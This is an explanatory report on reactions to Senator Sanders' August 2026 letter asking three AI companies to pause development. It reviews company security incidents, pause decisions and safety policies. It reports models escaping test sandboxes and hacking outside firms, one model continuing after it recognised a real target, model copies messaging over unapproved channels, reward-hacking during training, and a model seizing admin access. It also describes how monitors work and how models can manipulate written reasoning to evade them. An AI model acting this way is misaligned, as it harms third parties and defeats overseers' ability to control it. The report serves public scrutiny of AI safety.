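# Responses to Bernie Sanders' August 2026 Letter Asking AI Companies to Pause Development

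## What the letter said and what prompted it

On 10 August 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent United States senator from Vermont, asked the heads of three AI companies to pause AI development. He addressed his letter (Sanders, 2026) to Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Muse models. All three companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models existing or in development at a given time. Sanders quoted each company's past statements about when it would stop, argued that that time had come, and warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

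In the three weeks before the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, the first news report on the letter, also mentions that OpenAI had slowed the release of its latest model, Astra, the week before, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to support an international effort to pace development. Both events came before the letter of 10 August, so neither was a response to it.

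Sanders asked AI companies to "Pause AI development." He did not distinguish between a pause in the strict sense, which stops the development of more advanced models, and a partial pause, which stops only some of a company's training or testing.

### The argument

Sanders opened by claiming that new stories appear almost daily about the companies losing control of their technology. As evidence, he cited researchers who had just used AI to create new viruses, and wrote that in the wrong hands such work could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. He also cited OpenAI's loss of control of a model, which then hacked another company. Sanders called this "a clear violation of federal law," without naming a statute, and added that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control."

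Sanders then cited people whose alarm the companies might find harder to dismiss. According to the letter, one of the hacked companies spoke of "an unprecedented event," and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the incidents a wake-up call. Sanders also said the companies' own scientists had asked for "a pause button," but that phrase is his interpretation of the employees' statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, which is a more cautious request than a pause now.

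The letter's argument then relied on three company promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop development if a frontier model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. The same year OpenAI said that if capabilities reached a critical level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place.

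A critical threshold is the highest danger level in a company's safety policy, and each company defines its own. Sanders declared that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold" but did not say whose threshold he meant or cite an assessment of any model against one. In support, he quoted the head of the CIA, who according to the letter had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons." This part of the argument is thin. A break-in during a test can show that a company's controls failed without showing that the model had the capabilities described in its developer's policy. The incidents are more relevant to Anthropic's 2023 promise, which concerned safety procedures falling behind.

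Sanders then demanded that the three executives stand by their words and stop building machines that humans cannot control. If they did not take appropriate action, he wrote, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

### The security incidents

AI companies regularly test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice target inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Developers often reduce the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure everything it can do. The incidents Sanders cited all began in such tests.

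Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, made the first case public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. It had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was behind them. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced safeguards. During a hacking test the models had found a way out of their sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. OpenAI later described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and said it had deactivated the model.

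Sanders wrote before OpenAI had finished its investigation, and the full findings support his description of this case better than the first announcement did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the incident a "warning shot" and referred to dangerous actions "that no human directed." OpenAI had found that copies of the model were exchanging messages through channels it had not approved, the first dating from May. It also traced part of the behavior to reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The training had rewarded some attempts that involved cheating, and OpenAI thought this might have made the model more likely to cheat in the security test.

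OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The tests ran in an environment belonging to an outside firm, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had an open internet connection, although the models were instructed that they had none. At first the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 later recognized that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. An internal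 research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic stressed that no model had deliberately tried to escape, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way toward convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

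Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta explained that Irregular had misconfigured a test and so given a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that there had been no "sandbox escape". Meta said little else, but Reuters cited a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal systems.

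The word "similarly" in the letter therefore obscures a real difference. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, an interview on the US radio network NPR, Huo (2026) attributed the Meta and Anthropic cases to human error and said that only OpenAI's models "did kind of go rogue." Sanders' description of Anthropic's and Meta's models as having escaped is wrong if it means that they broke out of a sealed environment. It is fair if it means a loss-of-control incident, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer has set, because models at all three companies attacked outsiders whom nobody had chosen as targets. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest case.

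The incidents are weak evidence about products already on sale, because they involved reduced safeguards and Anthropic said the protections on its publicly available models would have blocked the behavior. But Sanders asked companies to stop development, and the break-ins happened during development.

Sanders could also have cited the hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported on days before the letter. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* puts the count at 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic models, chiefly Mythos 5. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Google had known since July of three cases in which its model got into real companies' systems, and disclosed them in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Sanders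 did not send the letter to Google, only to the three companies that had publicly disclosed incidents.

### The AI-designed viruses

The virus study appeared in *Science* on 6 August, four days before the letter. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the first complete virus genomes designed by an AI model. They used Evo, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. According to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, the team gave Evo extra training on ΦX174, a small and very well-studied virus, and about 15,000 of its relatives, then had it write new versions. They built 285 of these in the laboratory. Sixteen became working viruses, and some multiplied faster than natural ΦX174.

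All sixteen are bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and they pose no threat to people. Sanders did not mention this, and his phrase "the creation of potentially dangerous viruses" does not fit them. Someone who knew the study only from the letter could easily take them for human pathogens. The researchers hope that such viruses will help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In their experiments, mixtures of the new viruses overcame strains of E. coli that had become resistant to ΦX174.

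The study also has little to do with the companies Sanders addressed. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, developed Evo, so a pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would not have affected it. The result had also been public since September 2025, when the team posted a preliminary version of the paper and Science News covered it in *AI generated its first working genome*.

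Sanders' worry about misuse has better support than his account of the study. In a commentary in the same issue of Science, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, health security specialists at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not." According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they argued that nobody should use such methods to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) explains that the Evo team kept human viruses out of the training data so that Evo cannot write them. Hanke praised that choice and told Zimmer that the team had made it without guidance from anyone, so the experts' concern is with a later model whose makers are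 less careful. Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) reports that a federal policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research did not specifically address research done with AI.

### What Sanders asked for and left open

Sanders did not say how long the pause should last, which models it should cover or what would end it, so compliance is hard to judge. A company might delay one release, stop training its largest model or shut down its research, and call any of these a pause. The OpenAI promise, as Sanders quoted it, made strong safeguards the condition for restarting, but he did not say whether that would satisfy him.

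Sanders also set no deadline and asked no questions. Three days earlier, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had written to Zuckerberg about the Meta incident with a long list of questions, from the design of the sandbox to whether Meta had told any federal agency, and asked for written answers by 7 September. She did not ask for a pause, so Meta could satisfy her by replying, whereas Sanders wanted the companies to act. A company could reply to him without changing anything, or slow its work for its own reasons without mentioning the letter.

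The letter has no legal force and asks the companies to pause voluntarily. Only Sanders signed it, although he also spoke for his colleagues. State of AI's *Bernie Sanders Orders Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Halt AI Development* (2026), whose headline makes the request sound like a command, points out that the letter contained no bill. Sanders did not explain what the Senate would do. Axios thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, especially if a progressive led the effort. It expected public pressure for now, followed by investigations and subpoenas if the Democrats won either chamber in the November elections.

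Sanders had been campaigning on AI for months before the letter, mostly with proposals about its economics and infrastructure. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers, where companies train and run their models. Like the August letter, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites AI leaders' own remarks in favor of slowing down, including Amodei's. It also recalls the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a pause of at least six months. Sanders also argued that a ban on new data centers would protect jobs. In a Senate speech reported by Finviz, he cited his committee's estimate that nearly 100 million US jobs could disappear over the next decade. A second bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would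 give the public a direct ownership stake in the largest AI companies, according to Common Dreams. By June he was focusing more on the dangers of the technology itself. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) describes a long post in which he quoted Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton on the danger that AI could turn against humanity.

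Sanders made the threat of Senate action concrete on 3 September, when he announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, broadly AI that surpasses human intelligence, and repeated his demand for a pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released Astra the same day.

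## OpenAI: a partial training pause, then the release of Astra

OpenAI did not immediately respond to the New York Times on 10 August, and no later reply to Sanders appears to be public. On 18 August, eight days after the letter, the company announced that it had paused some of its training. TechSpot began its report on the announcement with Sanders' threat of Senate action and wondered how much the threat had influenced OpenAI's decision. It is unlikely to have done so, because OpenAI had started slowing down before Sanders wrote. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's long post of 1 September about Astra mentions him.

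### The promise Sanders quoted

The words "halt further development" come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI first published the policy in December 2023, and Sanders quoted the second version, from April 2025. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could cause severe harm in a way that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

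For hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and work out how to exploit them. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

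Read literally, the clause lets OpenAI resume development once it has worked out what protections a critical model needs. Sanders' version is stricter, because development stops until strong safeguards are in place. His version is closer to the framework as a whole, since a separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It is also unclear whether the clause requires OpenAI to stop work only on the model that crossed the threshold or on other advanced models too.

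OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

The framework also contains an exception that Sanders did not mention. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than its rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, without using this exception.

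### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI first halted some of its work in July, in response to the Hugging Face incident. According to its 26 August technical report, staff began shutting down the hacking test involved on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved, along with models derived from it.

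The slowdown was public knowledge before the letter. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported his remark on 7 August, along with the delay to Astra. The previous night, OpenAI had concluded from its tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. On the day of the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI still intended to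 release the model eventually.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of the slowdown. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

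The same day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment." He described progress as extremely rapid, called for shared safety standards across the field, and said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. He, too, described the pause as covering only some of the company's most advanced RL training.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers. The table shows what OpenAI has disclosed about what it stopped and what happened to each kind of work.

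| Work | Stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The main research model behind the Hugging Face attack | By 25 July | OpenAI deactivated it |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Some resumed under new controls; others needed further changes |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Probably by 4 August | The pause lasted two weeks; smaller-scale work followed |
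| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned RL run | No date given | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

### Whether the letter could have caused the pause

OpenAI did not give a start date for the two-week pause, as TechSpot pointed out. In a post on 18 August, the company described the pause in the past tense. If it lasted a full two weeks and had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, six days before the letter.

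OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra* (2026), supports this dating. It describes a two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, followed by smaller-scale work. That work was already under way on 18 August. "Two weeks" may be a round figure, but the pause could have begun after the letter only if it lasted about a week.

None of the stops with a known date came after the letter, but the hold on the largest run is harder to date. OpenAI wrote that it held back certain larger runs "for longer" than the rest of the training it had paused, which suggests that it stopped them all at about the same time. The letter might still have affected how long the hold lasted or how much OpenAI disclosed on 18 August. There is no direct evidence for either, and OpenAI had already publicized the Astra slowdown before Sanders wrote.

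OpenAI gave several reasons for slowing down but did not cite Sanders as one. In its post of 18 August, it named the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. At a briefing that day, according to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the incident had underscored their urgency. Altman gave a broader explanation in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* summarizes him as attributing the decision to a collection of research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment." These explanations are compatible, but they leave unclear how much of the pause was meant to secure test environments and how much was a response to the models' own behavior.

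### The new monitoring

Much of what OpenAI built during the slowdown was a system for monitoring its models as they train. It had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now requires monitoring for all RL training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, the requirement has covered every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal work.

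The system first uses simple detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

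OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Heath (2026) noted in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this is not 20% of everything OpenAI runs internally, but still called it "a substantial compute tax." Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is also an ongoing demand on OpenAI's computing power.

According to the technical report, the new system would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but earlier alerts had failed to prevent the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. About a week later, heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it.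 OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the models reached the open internet the next day.

OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It has since begun to define which behavior requires staff to intervene and who has the authority to stop a run. In late August it was still working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

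### Astra's rating and release

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large RL run, which is meant for future versions of Astra. The company said its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also found flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI separately tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported.

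OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. Its argument covered two dangers, the first being that people would use Astra for attacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated filters and account monitoring are meant to catch what the model does not refuse. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and planned to give more defenders access later.

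The second danger was that Astra would attack something on its own initiative, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved in that incident and added tempting targets that the models were not supposed to touch. With its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the behavior that had caused the incident, but weaker evidence about situations that OpenAI has not thought to test. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task if Astra appears to be doing something unauthorized, and warned users that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

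OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the release came with talk of a "generational leap" toward artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet" and said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The slowdown therefore delayed a major advance by weeks at most, and OpenAI was training Astra's successors again before the public could use Astra.

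### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI did not halt development in the way Sanders wanted, but it is less clear whether it broke its own halt clause. On 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and when it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could therefore argue that the clause never took effect. The framework also calls for extra protection around models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical threshold, and pausing the Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements is consistent with that rule.

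OpenAI controlled the timing of both decisions, which weakens this defense. It restarted its largest RL run four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold. It never publicly rated a model as Critical and then stopped developing it.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In 2025 OpenAI had described protections for High models but had not yet set a standard for Critical ones, which is why the framework called for a halt. In September it described such a standard in general terms, requiring safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from misusing the model and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI does not explain how robust or how quick is enough, or why a refusal rate of 91.5% meets the requirement when combined with the other protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness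 Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had raised the same problem about misuse safeguards for High models, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice." OpenAI left the fuller test results to Astra's system card, the technical document published with a new model.

There is a good case that OpenAI still acted responsibly. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" when no law required it to, and it disclosed the slowdown itself. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her view that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, a two-week pause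 could be adequate if it was long enough to fix the problem.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman added that the duration and robustness of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally." The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* was more skeptical, calling the norm fragile and noting that there was no outside referee.

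OpenAI's record this summer partly supports these doubts. The company repeatedly stressed, correctly, that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But its technical report also mentions another unreleased model from the same family, which gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI pointed out that this model differed from Astra in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behavior. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence also emerged, around the time of Astra's release, that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

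Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI, which had been preparing for models with strong hacking abilities since February, had not used its models to check its own sandbox earlier. Brockman replied that the company had begun building a more secure sandbox early in the year, and that earlier models would have made much less progress in finding flaws. OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

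Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in an essay that Kahn describes that OpenAI's ability to rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehavior was "progressively diminishing." Advanced models such as Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and models sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any down. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August also examines a model's actions and internal activity, but Pachocki was still describing a weakness in one of the safeguards OpenAI had cited when it released Astra.

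Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also saw the need to build defenses against dangerous AI as an argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Altman expected more delays. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the day OpenAI released Astra, he predicted that the company would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety."

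### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI is also changing the policy that Sanders quoted, the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious AI risks. On 18 August, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

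OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it was still working on the new version when it found that Astra might be Critical, and it rated the model against the 2025 definition on 1 September.

OpenAI has sound reasons for a revision. In its 18 August post, the company called for combining monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and release, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a model can do damage long before release. OpenAI also said it would involve outside organizations. But it did not say whether it would keep the promise to halt development, and it does not appear to have published the new version yet.

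According to Kahn, Pachocki wants the leading companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. This would make such promises harder to change. For now, OpenAI writes its own rules and decides whether it has met them.

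## Anthropic: a withdrawn pledge, a risk report and a partial pause

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the New York Times on 10 August, and no later reply to Sanders appears to be public. A follow-up letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, shows that Anthropic did reply to him after he asked about the security incidents. Four days after Sanders wrote, Anthropic published a risk report in which it defended continuing its work. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some of its testing and training.

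### The pledge Sanders quoted

Sanders called the companies' continued work "a betrayal of your own stated commitments." Anthropic made its commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop scaling up, hold back new models, or both, if it became able to build models for which it could not follow "the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL [AI Safety Level]." Sanders omitted "for the corresponding ASL" when he cited the pledge.

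Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter precautions for models that have more dangerous capabilities. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic had to protect such a model against theft before training it, and have experts test it intensively before releasing it.

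The missing words therefore narrow the promise. Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level whose required precautions the company could not meet, not whenever a safety procedure failed. But Anthropic did list the kind of event that worried Sanders, a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use," among the dangers that could arise before release.

Anthropic also advertised the pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies. The company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The 2023 text said that Anthropic might relax the precautions for a model if society's defenses improved, but that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

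### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic kept the commitment through several revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, more than five months before Sanders quoted the original.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic acknowledged that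 the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are the more demanding ones, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
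- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

For now, Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean a model that could double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even with such a model, Anthropic would not be obliged to delay if a careless rival were close behind, which is presumably when Sanders would most want a pause.

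Outside these situations, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

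Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if its policy did not require a pause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a month before the letter, kept the appendix on competitors.

### Whether Anthropic betrayed its pledge

In Anthropic's defense, it had already withdrawn its pledge to pause, so it could not be violating it. Anthropic announced the policy rewrite, and even outlets that don't focus on AI, such as PC Gamer, reported that the commitment was gone. Anthropic had also written in 2023 that the policy would evolve. Sanders dated the pledge correctly but did not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn it, so his readers could easily think it was still in force.

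Critics say that withdrawing the pledge was itself a betrayal, because a promise to stop means little if the company can cancel it when stopping becomes costly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such policies also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

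The timing supports this second argument. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, but would not automatically have forced a pause. There is no evidence that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid a pause. Still, the company gave up its firmest commitment as its models were approaching the capabilities for which it had written the policy.

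The charge of betrayal is therefore a fair criticism of what Anthropic did in February. It is weaker for August, because even the old pledge might not have required a pause then. The break-ins began with a setup mistake, and a company can make and fix a mistake and still be able to meet its own standards. Sanders would have had better evidence a few days later, when Anthropic disclosed a long lapse in one of the protections its safety levels required.

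### The August risk report

Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August. Sanders' letter cannot plausibly have prompted it. The previous report dated from February, so the policy already required a new one by about then, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the new report covered the period up to 15 July.

According to Axios's summary, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report. The fullest public account of the reasoning is Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic examined three dangers: models causing catastrophic harm on their own, AI automating research, and people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. These did not include hacking, which was Sanders' main evidence. Mowshowitz could see the argument that hacking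 alone is not catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

#### Models acting on their own

Anthropic treated the risk from misaligned models as the product of three factors: the chance that a model is misaligned, the expected harm if it is, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It applied this reasoning to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general, and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances.

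Anthropic expected little catastrophic harm from the problems it knew about. It thought a general problem would almost certainly have shown up in training or testing. It was less confident about a problem that appears only in particular circumstances, since tests might never reproduce them. But it argued that current models struggle to work out complex plans without writing them down, or to disguise what they are doing. It therefore thought that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it often enough that monitoring would probably catch it.

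Anthropic thought these steps pointed to a very low risk, but it raised its rating from "very low" to "low," citing the recent security incidents and its own increased uncertainty.

Mowshowitz agreed that a general problem would probably have been discovered, but found the reassurance about hidden, occasional misalignment weak. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it assumed, because it had found its own break-ins so late. He was inclined to call the risk medium. Anthropic conceded that its monitoring did not cover all internal use of its models, and that a sufficiently perceptive model could predict some of the gaps.

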